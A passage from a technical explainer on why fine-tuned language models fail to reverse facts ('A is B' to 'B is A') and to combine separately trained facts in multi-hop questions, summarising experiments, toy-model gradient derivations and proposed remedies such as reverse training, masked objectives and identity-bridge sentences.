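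The advantage of in-context learning therefore depends on how well the model uses a long context. Two models are too few to show how large a model needs to be for this, and a small model from 2026 may well handle long contexts better than an 8-billion-parameter model from 2024. A quick way to check whether a particular model can do it is to ask the rephrasing questions with the documents in context.

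## Why facts trained in one direction fail in reverse

A model fine-tuned on "A is B" does not learn to produce A when given B, a failure that Berglund and colleagues named the *reversal curse*. The model has no such trouble when the same sentence is in its context. The arithmetic of a single training step explains most of this difference, and the remedies tried since 2023 show how far that explanation holds.

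### The original experiment

The table shows what percentage of the time the largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, wrote exactly the expected words after fine-tuning on the fictitious celebrities.

| Order in the training sentences | Question in the same order | Question in reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0 | 0.0 |
| Description, then name | 96.7 | 0.1 |

The score of 50.0 is low partly because descriptions are harder to match exactly than names. Berglund and colleagues tried to raise the reverse accuracy in the right-hand column by varying the learning rate and batch size, enlarging the data from about 3,000 examples to 40,000, rewriting the facts as questions and answers, and switching to Llama models. It stayed near zero.

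Order mattered for instructions too. Llama-1 models answered more than 80 percent of questions correctly when the instructions they were trained on gave each question before its answer. When the instructions gave the answer first ("Answer with this when you see that question"), accuracy was below 7 percent.

The best-known figures come from questions about real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79 percent of the time, which gave Berglund and colleagues 1,573 pairs of parent and child. When asked for the child of each of those parents, it succeeded 33 percent of the time. The two percentages come from different sets of questions, though people often quote them side by side. On the 1,573 pairs, GPT-4's score for naming the parent is 100 percent, because the pairs came from its own answers. The result is also indirect evidence, since the researchers did not know what text GPT-4 had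 trained on.

### Inverse search in invented biographies

Fine-tuning might be too brief for a model to learn facts properly. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, tested this by training models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each biography began with the person's name and gave six attributes, such as birth date, university and employer. The models also trained on questions and answers about half of the people, including questions that gave the attributes and asked for the name, and were then tested on the other half.

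Accuracy was near zero even when the question listed all six attributes and asked only for a first name. Training on five differently worded biographies per person did not help, nor did shuffling the sentences and repeating the full name in each one. Using larger models and biographies of up to 5 million people made no difference either. The models answered such questions only when the training biographies put some attributes before the first mention of the name.

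The models had seen inverse questions and answers about tens of thousands of people, so unfamiliarity with the task doesn't explain the failure. Models trained on varied biographies could also recall the attributes from the names, so a failure to learn the facts doesn't explain it either. Allen-Zhu and Li found a similar gap in GPT-4, which could give the next sentence of *Pride and Prejudice* 65.9 percent of the time but the preceding one only 0.8 percent.

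### One training step

Berglund and colleagues suggest that models fail in reverse because training on "A is B" adjusts the weights according to how well the model predicts B from A, without taking later questions about B into account. A toy model, close to one that *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) analysed, makes this explanation precise.

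Treat each name or title as one token. It has an input vector $v$, which the model uses when it reads the token, and an output vector $u$, which it uses when it scores the token as an answer. A single matrix $W$ connects them. The score and probability of answer $y$ after $x$ are

$$s(y \mid x) = u_y \cdot W v_x \qquad\qquad p(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{s(y \mid x)}}{\sum_z e^{s(z \mid x)}}$$

One gradient step on "A then B", with learning rate $\eta$, changes the matrix by

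$$\Delta W = \eta \Big( u_B - \sum_z p(z \mid A)\, u_z \Big) v_A^{\top}$$

Suppose all the input vectors have length 1 and are orthogonal, meaning that the product of any two different ones is zero, and the same holds for the output vectors. The forward and reverse scores then change by

$$\Delta s(B \mid A) = \eta\,\big(1 - p(B \mid A)\big) \qquad\qquad \Delta s(A \mid B) = -\eta\, p(A \mid A)\,(v_A \cdot v_B) = 0$$

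The forward score rises quickly while the model is still wrong and more slowly as it improves. The reverse score doesn't change, because the step only changes what $W$ does with the input $v_A$, and in the reverse question the input is $v_B$.

Suppose there are four tokens: Daphne Barrington, her film, another director and another film. $W$ starts at 0, so every answer has a probability of 0.25, and $\eta = 1$. The first step raises her film's score after "Daphne Barrington" by 0.75 and lowers each of the other three scores by 0.25.

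| Training steps | Film, given Barrington | Barrington, given film |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.65 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.92 | 0.25 |

Real vectors overlap a little, but this helps the reverse direction only slightly. If Barrington's and the film's input vectors have a product of 0.1, and so do their output vectors, the first step raises the forward score by 0.725. In the reverse direction, Barrington's score rises by only 0.0075 relative to the other director's, about a hundredth as much.

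Zhu and colleagues prove that, for random vectors of high enough dimension, the training loss can become arbitrarily small while the reverse loss stays large. This holds even when the training data contain other pairs in both orders, which might have taught the model that the relation is reversible. They found the same failure in a 24-layer transformer trained on 140 pairs in both orders and 60 in only one order. The model did no better than guessing when tested on those 60 pairs in the missing order.

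A loss function that treated both orders alike would remove the asymmetry. But as Zhu and colleagues point out, the model would then also learn "tall is John" from "John is tall".

### Both names in the context

When the fact is in the context, the weights don't have to connect Barrington to her film. Through *attention*, each position in a transformer collects information from earlier positions, in proportions that the model computes from the text. The question comes after the whole sentence, so its last position can attend to the film, the name, or both. The film's activations may already contain information about the name, because the name came just before it.

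When a fact is in the context, the question comes after both names, whichever order the fact gives them in. The weights only need to supply a general procedure for finding the earlier mention of whatever the question is about and copying what goes with it. Pretraining gives a model a lot of practice at this, and the procedure works even for names that weren't in the training data. Zhu and colleagues also found no reversal failure when they put their synthetic facts in the context.

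### Training on reversed text

If the toy model is right, training on text that puts the film before the name should fix the problem. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on each text twice, once as written and once reversed. Reversing the word order turns the Barrington sentence into "Time Through Journey A of director the is Barrington Daphne". Another version keeps names intact, and a third cuts the text into random segments and reverses only the order of the segments. The table shows the percentage of correct answers to reverse questions after they fine-tuned Llama-2 7B on the fictitious celebrities.

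| Training text | Name from description | Description from name |
|---|---|---|
| Original only | 0.0 | 4.0 |
| With reversed copies, names intact | 89.7 | 6.0 |
| With reversed copies, segments of up to 25 tokens | 99.0 | 70.0 |

The model could produce a phrase if the reversed text kept its words in their original order. Descriptions are long, so keeping only names intact did little to help the model produce them. On the invented biographies, word-by-word reversal gave 99.3 percent accuracy for last names but 0.0 percent for full names, because it also reversed the order of the words in each name.

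The text before the name also matters. With names intact, the models recovered 99.0 percent of full names when given all six attributes, but none when given only the birth date. A reversed biography puts the name after all the attributes, so the models had learned to predict it from all of them together.

The method does little harm to general ability. A model with 1.4 billion parameters averaged 48.8 percent on standard tests after training on a trillion tokens in both directions, with the backward text reversed by random segments. Forward training alone gave 47.5 percent with the same text and 49.4 percent with twice as much.

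These results fit the toy model well, but they don't show that a model can reverse a fact. The reversed copy already has the film before the name, so the test question is no longer a strict reversal.

### Masked training and diffusion models

Another group of remedies leaves the text alone and changes what the model has to predict. The probability of two tokens occurring together can be split in two ways:

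$$p(x_1, x_2) = p(x_1)\,p(x_2 \mid x_1) = p(x_2)\,p(x_1 \mid x_2)$$

Next-token training teaches a model to predict each token from the ones before it, so training on "A is B" teaches it to produce B from A, but not A from B. Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024) blame the reversal curse on this in *The Factorization Curse*, and *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) also attributes part of it to the training objective. Masked training instead blanks out some tokens and has the model fill them in from the text on both sides.

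Models can fail to recall a fact in reverse even when they train on context from both sides of a missing token. Kitouni and colleagues trained models on pairs of made-up keys and values. Those trained to predict the next token scored 100 percent forwards and 0 percent backwards. Those trained to fill in a fixed share of masked tokens scored 21 percent forwards and 22 percent backwards, partly because a fixed share rarely hides a whole key or value. When the share varied at random between none and all, the model scored 100 percent in both directions. On 10,000 invented biographies, this last method recovered 68 percent of names from birth dates.

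Coda-Forno and colleagues looked for the part of masked training that lets models recall facts in reverse. They trained BERT-Large with ordinary masking. To adapt the idea to Gemma-3 4B, they showed it a copy of each sentence with blanks before it had to write the full sentence. They also trained small models from scratch on three-token abstract facts. In a control condition, they never masked the *source*, the item that comes first in the training fact. The table gives reverse accuracy in percent.

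| Facts | Masked training | Next-token training after a copy with blanks | Source never blanked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract, three tokens | 100 | 99.5 | 0 |
| Nonsense comparisons | 60.2 | 16.7 | 0 |
| Celebrities | 86.4 | 45.0 | 0 |

The first two columns don't show which method is better, since BERT and Gemma differ in much more than their training. The last column shows that the model learned to predict Barrington from her film only if training required that prediction at some point. In a further test, the second item was never blanked out during training. The model then failed at the forward question as well, despite having seen that item in every training example, because reading a token as a clue doesn't teach a model to produce it.

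Diffusion language models, which start with blanks and fill them in over several rounds, use a similar objective and suffer much less from the reversal curse. Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* that the objective can't fully explain this. Masking "A is B" trains the model to fill the blank in "___ is B", but the reverse question puts the blank after B, as in "B is ___".

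This explanation separates what the model stores from how it retrieves it. In a one-layer model, a token B at position $j$ adds $\alpha_{ij} Y_{A,B}$ to the score for putting A at position $i$. The attention weight $\alpha_{ij}$ depends on position, but the stored term $Y_{A,B}$, which corresponds to $u_A \cdot W v_B$ in the toy model, does not. Masked training in the forward order raises $Y_{A,B}$, and the model can use the same term to answer the reverse question if it also attends to B when B comes before A.

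A model's architecture, including how it encodes position, affects reverse accuracy even when the training objective is the same. Jeon and colleagues trained one-layer diffusion models on sequences of ten tokens in the forward order only. Reverse accuracy was 11.5 percent with a learned vector for each position, 43.1 percent with rotary encoding (the usual choice in current models), and 99.8 percent with an encoding that only adjusts attention by the distance between tokens. All three scored at least 98 percent in the forward direction. In LLaDA, a large diffusion model, fine-tuning on forward facts about parents and children steadily raised the probability of the correct name in reverse questions, though it remained below the forward probability.

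### One stored fact or two

Evidence from Coda-Forno and colleagues suggests that the remedied models had learned two separate associations, one for each direction, rather than a single fact that works in both.

The researchers compared the model's activations just before it answered a forward question with those just before it answered the reverse. If the model stored both directions as a single fact, these activations should be closer together than those for unrelated facts, but they were far apart under both kinds of masked training. The researchers then tested whether a consistent step led from each fact to its reverse, as a similar step can lead from "king" to "queen" and from "man" to "woman". A linear classifier could not distinguish the step between a fact and its reverse from the step to some other fact. In Gemma, the steps to reversals resembled steps to unrelated facts, while in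 BERT they resembled steps to other facts about the same source.

The distances alone are fairly weak evidence. The activations came from the point where the model has to answer one question with the film and the other with the name, so they would differ to some extent even if both answers drew on one stored fact. The classifier could also detect only linear patterns, and Coda-Forno and colleagues accept that a more complicated mapping might exist. But the control condition also suggests that forward training didn't store a fact that worked in both directions, because the model needed practice at predicting the source.

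The shared storage in the diffusion models is consistent with this, because it covers two ways of predicting A from B. Jeon and colleagues show that "___ is B" and "B is ___" use the same term, $Y_{A,B}$. The forward question requires predicting B from A, which uses $Y_{B,A}$, a different entry in the matrix. Masked training fills in both entries, which agrees with the two separate associations that Coda-Forno and colleagues describe.

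### How the model represents a name

The toy model gives each person one vector as an input and another as an output, with nothing to show that both belong to the same person. Wang and Sun (2025) think that real models have a similar problem, in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?* The lower layers build a representation of a name the model reads, while the upper layers build a representation of a name it is about to write, and the model may not connect the two.

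Wang and Sun first removed names and represented each entity as a single learned vector. They trained ordinary left-to-right transformers on many pairs in both directions and on others in only one. On the missing directions, the models scored between 0.81 and 0.98 in mean reciprocal rank, which averages 1 divided by the position of the correct answer in the model's ranking. These scores are somewhat inflated because Wang and Sun reported the checkpoint with the best test score, but they are still far from failure. When the researchers gave each entity a two-token name, accuracy fell to 0.0 percent.

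A deeper network trained for 3 million steps on thousands of two-way examples can learn the general rule. This counts against the view that next-token prediction makes reversal impossible, and it limits what can be concluded from the toy model.

Names bring a second difficulty, which is that similar names share tokens. If entities $a$ and $b$ activate overlapping parts of a layer, with activations $\alpha$ and $\beta$, a training step changes the representation of $a$ by

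$$\Delta a = -\eta\,\lVert \alpha \rVert^2 \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial a} - \eta\,(\alpha \cdot \beta)\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial b}$$

The second term is interference from what the model is learning about $b$. Wang and Sun built a model that predicts the representation of the next entity instead of its name, and it learned to reverse facts. Its accuracy fell as more entities shared a first or last token, and in deeper models it dropped to almost nothing when 20 entities shared one. Adding a memory layer that gave each name its own slot helped a great deal, but only when the model was also trained to predict representations. The design is still far from working on ordinary text, because it requires knowing in advance where each name ends, and the memory layer assumes that each entity has only one name.

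### The identity bridge

Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, kept next-token training and added sentences that contain no information, such as "The name of Alice is Alice". This could help because $W$ in their one-layer model is the product of two trained matrices, so long training favours a solution with a small *nuclear norm*, the sum of the matrix's singular values. Matrices with regular patterns tend to have smaller nuclear norms.

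A simplified case with one couple shows the effect. Let the columns stand for reading Alice or Bob and the rows for answering Alice or Bob:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & t \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The lower-left 1 represents the trained fact that Alice's husband is Bob, the diagonal comes from the identity sentences, and $t$ represents the untrained reverse. The nuclear norm is about 2.24 if $t = 0$ and 2 if $t = 1$, so the simplest solution includes the reverse. Without the identity sentences, the diagonal is zero and the norm is $1 + |t|$, so the simplest solution has $t = 0$. The full proof also assumes that "husband" and "wife" already have opposite vectors.

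Ma and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on facts about 100 made-up couples. The plain sentences about Alice's name failed completely. Combining "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice" with six copies of each forward fact led the model to answer about half of the reverse questions correctly, compared with almost none after training on forward facts alone.

The successful sentence does more than the theory suggests. It has the model produce Alice's name after the word "wife", which agrees with the finding that the source must be a prediction target, and it spells out how the two relations fit together. Still, no training example puts Bob before Alice, so this is closer to a real reversal than training on reversed text. But the result is fragile. Accuracy was almost 100 percent when the names were single-token numbers, about 50 percent for two-token names and 10 percent for three-token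 names. A small change in weight decay, a setting that keeps weights small, reduced accuracy from 50 to 12 percent.

### Checks before calling the problem solved

The reverse of a statement doesn't always follow from it. For example, "Alice likes Bob" doesn't imply that Bob likes Alice. If Tom is John's parent, the valid reverse is that John is Tom's child, so the relation has to change along with the order. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* includes this requirement for an inverse relation in its definition.

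A remedy can also make a model reverse relations that hold in only one direction. Kitouni and colleagues tested this with chains in which A leads to B and B leads to C, so a model that treats every relation as reversible can't determine whether A or C is the right answer. After training on copies with the entities swapped, a model answered only about half of the questions correctly and wrongly reversed the relation 44 percent of the time. Marking the swapped copies with a separator removed the errors. Coda-Forno and colleagues found no such errors in their masked models, which never completed "glon are more dangerous than" with "femp" after training on "femp are more dangerous than glon". Jeon and colleagues leave the question open for diffusion models.

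Some valid questions have several correct answers. The invented biographies allow 67,200 birth dates for 100,000 people, so many people share a birth date, and even a perfect model couldn't always give the expected name. A tester should either accept every correct name or use descriptions that fit only one person.

The tester also needs to search the training data for anything that puts the cue before the answer, including question-and-answer examples, reversed copies, and masked examples that ask for the source. A remedy that relies on such examples can still be useful, but the claim becomes that the model has practised both directions, rather than that it can reverse facts. The test should include long names, names that share words, and questions that give only one of several known attributes, since each of these has made an otherwise successful remedy fail. With the identity bridge, the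 tester should also count how often the model repeats the name in the question, because Ma and colleagues found that their models learned this shortcut first.

Once a remedy lets a model recall a fact in both directions, a tester can check whether the directions share one stored fact by changing one and testing the other. For example, they could fine-tune the model on a new director for "A Journey Through Time", stated only with the director's name first. If the model still answers Daphne Barrington when asked who directed the film, the correction has changed only one of two separate associations. Anyone who updates facts by fine-tuning would then have to train each correction in both directions.

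## Combining separately trained facts

A multi-hop deduction combines at least two facts, each in the direction the model was trained on, whereas a reversal uses a single fact in the untrained direction. For example, to name the prize that Daphne Barrington's film won, a model has to get from Barrington to the film and then from the film to the Silver Lantern. Each step is a *hop*, and the film is the *bridge*. Researchers call it *out-of-context reasoning* when a model draws an inference like this from its training data, with none of the evidence in its context.

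### Shortcuts that look like deduction

The tester first asks about each fact separately, because a model that hasn't learned both can't combine them. The model must then answer the combined question without writing out any intermediate steps. If it can first write down the film's title, the title is in its context and the model only has to recall the second fact, which is easier.

A correct answer may still come from a shortcut. If any document mentions both Barrington and the Silver Lantern, the model can link the two directly and ignore the film. Yang, Kassner and colleagues, in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, therefore exclude questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in the training text. The model may also guess correctly. One of Yang and colleagues' examples asks which country hosted the Summer Olympics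 in the year Scarlett Johansson was born, and a model could guess the United States without knowing the year. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, catch such guesses by deleting the name or the first relation from a question and discarding the question if the model still answers it correctly.

Fine-tuning can create a shortcut of its own. In *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, Shi (2026) trained a separate low-rank adapter for each test case, so each adapter had very few new words to produce. In most of the two-hop cases, the correct answer was the word the adapter had just learned, and ordinary fine-tuning got 81 to 89 percent of these right. When the new word was the bridge, it got only about 30 percent right, and 25 to 56 percent of the errors were that word, such as "Japan" when the question asked for a head of state. Some of the high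 score may therefore come from repeating the new word.

It also matters whether the model already knew one of the facts from pretraining. If it did, a correct answer still requires deduction, but joining a new fact to an old one is much easier than joining two new facts.

### Facts apart, together and in context

Balesni and colleagues invented 693 chains, each linking a person, a spouse and a city. In one, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in a city called Showing. The combined question is where Russ's spouse was born. For 450 chains, the training data included both facts and the answer to the combined question, so that the models could learn how to answer such questions. For the other 243, the data included only the separate facts. Every question appeared in 30 wordings.

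Four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, learned the separate facts and could usually combine them by writing out the steps. They scored 0 percent when they had to answer the 243 held-out questions directly. A model could score zero and still slightly favor the right city, so the researchers also compared the loss on the correct answers with the loss on the same answers shuffled between questions. In the two models where they could measure this, the losses were nearly identical throughout training.

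Llama 3 8B's accuracy rose above zero when both facts of a chain were always in the same training document. It also rose above zero without fine-tuning when the prompt contained both facts, shuffled among those of ten other chains.

The same-document result is weak evidence of deduction, because the model can link Russ to Showing without using Hay. Accuracy dropped when facts about three other couples were placed between the two facts, and it fell to chance with ten couples, although the loss was still lower for the correct answers than for shuffled ones. A stricter test would compare the model with one that picks a random city from the right document.

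*ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, 2026) measured the advantage of context in newer models, using DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron with reasoning turned off. The questions combined real facts from Wikidata, and each model was tested only on chains in which it knew every fact. The models answered 37 to 64 percent of two-hop questions correctly from memory. They answered 100 percent correctly when the prompt stated the facts with invented names, among 16 decoy chains. The models had learned the original facts in pretraining, so the difficulty of combining facts from memory isn't limited to fine-tuning.

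Models can also fail to combine facts given in context. Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?*, found that distracting premises in the prompt tended to reduce models to guessing. The decoys in *ImplicitHop* had no such effect at two hops, but another of its tests was much harder. Given a list of connections among 50 to 60 points, the models could almost always name a direct neighbour of a given point, but they could name a point exactly two steps away only 9 to 40 percent of the time.

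### Two lookups in one pass

A transformer computes each next token by passing activations through its layers in a fixed order. To answer the question about the prize directly, it must identify the film in an earlier layer than the one that stores the fact about the prize. If the fact about the prize is in layer 10 and the fact about the director is in layer 20, the model identifies the film only after the layer where it could have retrieved the prize.

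Layer order can't be the whole explanation. Balesni and colleagues point out that if training put facts in random layers, about half of the pairs would be in the right order by chance, and accuracy should be about 50 percent instead of zero. The model also failed to combine the facts when they forced the right order by training the marriages only in layers 0 to 12 of Llama 3 8B and the birthplaces only in layers 12 to 24.

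They suspect that the bridge has the wrong form. The fact about Barrington teaches a model to *produce* the film's title, while the fact about the prize teaches it what to do when it *reads* the title. The toy model used earlier for reversals, with its orthogonal input vectors $v$, output vectors $u$ and matrix $W$, shows why this matters. Suppose that $W$ has stored both facts perfectly, with $B$ for Barrington, $F$ for the film and $P$ for the prize:

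$$W = u_F v_B^{\top} + u_P v_F^{\top}$$

Reading Barrington's name gives $W v_B = u_F$, the vector for producing the title. Passing this result through the matrix again gives

$$W u_F = (v_B \cdot u_F)\,u_F + (v_F \cdot u_F)\,u_P$$

The prize's share of the result is $v_F \cdot u_F$, which is zero unless the vector for producing the title ($u_F$) resembles the vector for reading it ($v_F$). When the title is in the context, the model starts from $v_F$ instead, and the result is the prize vector at full strength, $W v_F = u_P$.

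Balesni and colleagues tried to correct the bridge by adding a loss. One version trained the activations at layer 10 to predict the bridge's name, and another trained them to resemble the name's input vector. Both worked on the training chains but not on new ones.

### Joining a new fact to an old one

Some new facts do combine with what a model already knows. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts*, fine-tuned models on sentences such as "John Doe lives in Tokyo". Asked what language people speak in John Doe's city, the models answered "Japanese". In their account, *informative* components store the new fact as a change in the weights, *upstream* components query it, and *downstream* components process the result. Pretraining builds the upstream and downstream components, so fine-tuning only has to supply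 the fact. They also found that a model can learn a fact in early or late layers, and that the location affects how the fact generalizes. This is consistent with lookups happening in order, since the model must retrieve Tokyo early enough for later layers to get from Tokyo to Japanese.

In their 2025 revision, Balesni and colleagues added an experiment of this kind. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on 17 small sets of facts linking fictional people to real things, such as a person's favourite programming language, and then asked questions such as who created that person's favourite language. The model recalled over 99 percent of the new facts and about 65 percent of the facts it needed from earlier training, but answered only roughly 20 percent of the questions that required combining the two. This is less than a third of the share it could have answered by combining the facts it recalled.

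They regard shortcuts as impossible here, which may be slightly too strong. One of their examples is Nadia Hassan-Virtanen, who was born in Finland. Virtanen is a common Finnish surname, so a model might guess the country from the name alone, and comparing its answers with shuffled ones wouldn't reveal this. Surnames don't suggest programming languages, so this problem affects only some of the questions.

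Shi gives the best evidence that the form of the bridge causes the failure. The experiments replaced facts that models had already learned, for example by training a model that someone is now a citizen of Japan and then asking it to name the head of state of that person's country. Three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters correctly answered 51 to 54 percent of such questions from what they had learned before the change, and 30 percent after ordinary fine-tuning.

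Shi then recorded the original model's activations as it read "This is about Japan" and copied them into the fine-tuned model at the end of the phrase describing the person's country. In Qwen2.5-7B, this raised accuracy on fill-in-the-blank versions of the questions to about 55 percent, compared with 21 to 28 percent before, depending on the training method. Copying in activations for the old country or an unrelated one gave at most 20 percent. The fine-tuned model could still identify Japan's head of state, but fine-tuning hadn't produced activations that the later layers could use as "Japan".

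The remedy adds this requirement to the training loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{read}} = \frac{\lVert h_t(d) - e_t(o) \rVert^2}{\lVert e_t(o) \rVert^2}$$

Here $d$ is a phrase such as "the country of citizenship of" followed by the person's name, $h_t(d)$ is the activation at its last token in layer $t$, and $e_t(o)$ is the original model's activation when it reads the new country's name, $o$. Another term keeps other people's countries unchanged. With both terms, the models answered 62 to 71 percent of the questions, more than they had answered with their own facts. The two additional losses that Balesni and colleagues had tried did no better than ordinary fine-tuning in the same test, probably because they pushed activations toward the vector for writing a name or toward its raw input vector, and a middle layer normally receives neither. In every question the second fact came from pretraining,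 so the results don't show that the remedy would work for two new facts.

### What very long training adds

Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, trained small transformers from scratch on random facts about 2,000 invented entities, along with many two-hop questions and answers. After 14,000 updates, a model had learned its training data almost perfectly but correctly answered at most 9.2 percent of new two-hop questions. Training for about 50 times as long raised its accuracy on these questions to nearly 100 percent. Such improvement long after a model has fitted its training data is called *grokking*.

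This may happen because combining facts lets the model store fewer items than memorising every answer. There were 40,000 facts, 20 for each entity. In one run, the training data also included 7.2 two-hop answers for each of the 38,000 facts available for building them, so a model that memorised everything separately would store 313,600 items. It could instead store the 40,000 facts in its lower layers and a second copy of up to 38,000 in its upper layers, at most 78,000 items, and combine them when a question required it. Training with weight decay gradually favours the more compact solution. Wang and colleagues found this arrangement when they examined the activations, with the bridge appearing in layer 5 of 8.

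The other 2,000 facts appeared in training only on their own. Accuracy on questions combining two of them stayed at zero even after 2 million updates, because nothing in training pushed the model to store a copy of them in its upper layers. The facts in the 243 held-out chains about spouses and cities also appeared only on their own, so longer training alone would probably not have enabled the model to combine them.

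In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) separated the two hops in a similar experiment. The table shows the results on new two-hop questions, grouped by whether each fact had also been part of two-hop training examples.

| | Second fact practised in two-hop questions | Second fact trained only on its own |
|---|---|---|
| First fact practised in two-hop questions | Near-perfect | Near chance |
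| First fact trained only on its own | Improved late in training | Near chance |

Whether the model can combine two facts depends on the second fact. When the model answers a single-fact question, its lower layers already find the answer, and the upper layers only have to turn it into a word. The upper layers are never trained to use the answer to look up something else. This may also explain why new facts combine with old ones, since pretraining text probably contains many sentences that use a well-known fact as the second step. *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling*, which measures how much models of different sizes can learn, also suggests that a model must learn each fact twice to answer two-hop questions directly, but only once if it writes out the steps.

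Changing the architecture can avoid this duplication. Zhang and colleagues gave the top four layers the same weights as the bottom four, so the model could use a single stored copy for either hop. The model then generalized in all four cases. Instead of changing the architecture, *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) adds training examples that map each bridge to itself, much like the sentences about Alice's name that helped with reversals. These examples also let the model answer two-hop questions in artificial data.

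A model can decide which of two people is older by looking up both ages in the same layers and then comparing them, so comparisons don't need a second copy of the facts. After very long training, Wang and colleagues' transformers could compare entities whose attributes had appeared only as separate facts.

### Evidence spread over many documents

In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested whether models can work out a hidden value from many training examples, none of which states it. For example, they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on distances between "City 50337" and known cities at least 2,000 kilometres away. One distance only places the city somewhere on a circle, so identifying it requires several. The fine-tuned model could often identify the city as Paris and answer questions about its country and food.

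The study also gave GPT-3.5 the examples in context and compared each method with a baseline that usually swapped the names in the questions. Fine-tuning did better than in-context learning on all five tasks.

| Task | Training examples | Hidden value | In-context learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | Distances to known cities | Which city it is | Failed |
| Coins | Individual coin flips | Chance of heads | Failed |
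| Functions | Inputs and outputs of a named function | What the function does | Above baseline |
| Mixture of functions | Outputs from an unnamed set of functions | Which functions are in the set | Above baseline |
| Parity | Whether sums of hidden 0s and 1s are odd or even | Each hidden number | Failed |

The comparison was uneven. The prompts held at most 200 examples, while fine-tuning used about 5,000 for each city and up to 32,000 for parity. Treutlein and colleagues chose the tasks to demonstrate learning from fine-tuning and did not try to improve the prompts. They also report that GPT-4 did better in context in preliminary tests. Still, the number of examples is probably not the main reason for the in-context failures. Increasing the examples from 10 to 200 made little difference, and 200 flips are plenty to distinguish a coin that lands heads 70 percent of the time from a fair one.

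Fine-tuning may succeed here because the model combines the evidence during training rather than when it answers. Every distance example adjusts how the model treats the same name, and treating "City 50337" like Paris lowers the loss on all of them. The name is also always in the question and never in the answer, so the model learns to read it as a city, which later lookups require.

Wang and colleagues found something similar in a harder comparison task. For some entities, their transformer's training data included only comparisons with other entities, not the attributes themselves. The transformer still inferred most of the missing values and answered 99.3 percent of the test questions correctly. Gemini 1.5 Pro, with relevant facts retrieved into its context, scored 37.3 percent, compared with 33.3 percent for guessing. The transformer had trained at length on this one task, and Gemini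 1.5 Pro is an old model, so the gap is weak evidence of how current models would perform.

### Valid inferences and hallucinations

A fine-tuned model can also infer things that don't follow from its training data. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Generalization or Hallucination?* that the same mechanism, associating concepts that occur together, produces both valid inferences and hallucinations. Their experiments on five language models support this.

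Suppose the training data state that Anna lives in Paris and speaks French, and that Ben lives in Paris. In a simplified version of their problem, the columns stand for Anna and Ben and the rows for Paris and French:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & t \end{pmatrix}$$

The three 1s are the trained facts, and $t$ is the score for Ben speaking French, which no document mentions.

Huang and colleagues studied a transformer with one layer and one attention head. Its value matrix $W_V$ converts what the model reads into a vector, and its output matrix $W_O$ converts that vector into scores for the possible answers. The model learned to make the inference when the two matrices were separate but failed when they were merged into one, although only their product $W_O W_V$ affects the scores.

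Gradient descent favours a different solution in each case. With one merged matrix, it tends towards the smallest sum of squared entries, here $3 + t^2$, so $t$ stays at 0. With two matrices, it tends towards the smallest nuclear norm of their product, which favours $t = 1$, as it did for Alice and Bob. Intuitively, Anna's facts push the output vectors for "Paris" and "French" in the same direction. When the model then learns that Ben lives in Paris, his vector moves in that direction too, which raises the score for French.

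The calculation is the same if Anna collects stamps instead of speaking French, so the model would infer that Ben collects stamps. Experimenters testing whether a model has made a deduction should therefore include some unrelated attributes and check that the model does *not* carry them over. This fits the earlier suggestion that fine-tuned Gemini scored above chance on simple syllogisms because of word associations.

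A model can sometimes recall a fact but not generalize from it in a given task, such as combining it with another fact. *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026) calls such a fact *inert* in that task. Testing whether a linear formula can extract the fact from the model's activations before fine-tuning predicts generalization better than testing recall does.

### Which deductions survive in the weights

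The results depend mostly on whether the model has to perform one lookup after another.

| Inference | What the model must do when it answers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Two new facts in a chain | Use the result of one new lookup in another | 0 percent |
| A new fact followed by an old one | Use the result of a new lookup in a familiar one | About 20 to 30 percent |
| Comparison of two facts | Look up both at the same depth | Reliable in small transformers after very long training |
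| Hidden value behind many examples | Look up a value that training has already worked out | Above baseline on five tasks, but unreliable |
| Property that often accompanies another | Follow one association | Often succeeds, but also produces false facts |

Most of these results are what we would expect if the model looks up facts layer by layer. Single and simultaneous lookups need only one copy of each fact, but a chain needs the later fact in a later layer, and ordinary training on separate facts doesn't favor storing it there. Layer order alone doesn't explain why chains of two new facts fail every time, so the explanation must also include the mismatch between producing a name and reading it.

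The same account predicts that longer chains are harder, because each additional hop needs more layers. In the tests by Detkov and colleagues, accuracy from memory fell to at most 12 percent at four hops. When the facts are in the context, the mismatch doesn't arise because the model reads the names directly, but it still has to follow the chain within a limited number of layers. Kimi, the best of the three models at this, combined three facts from its prompt 99 percent of the time, but six only 29 percent.

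## Changes of persona and behaviour

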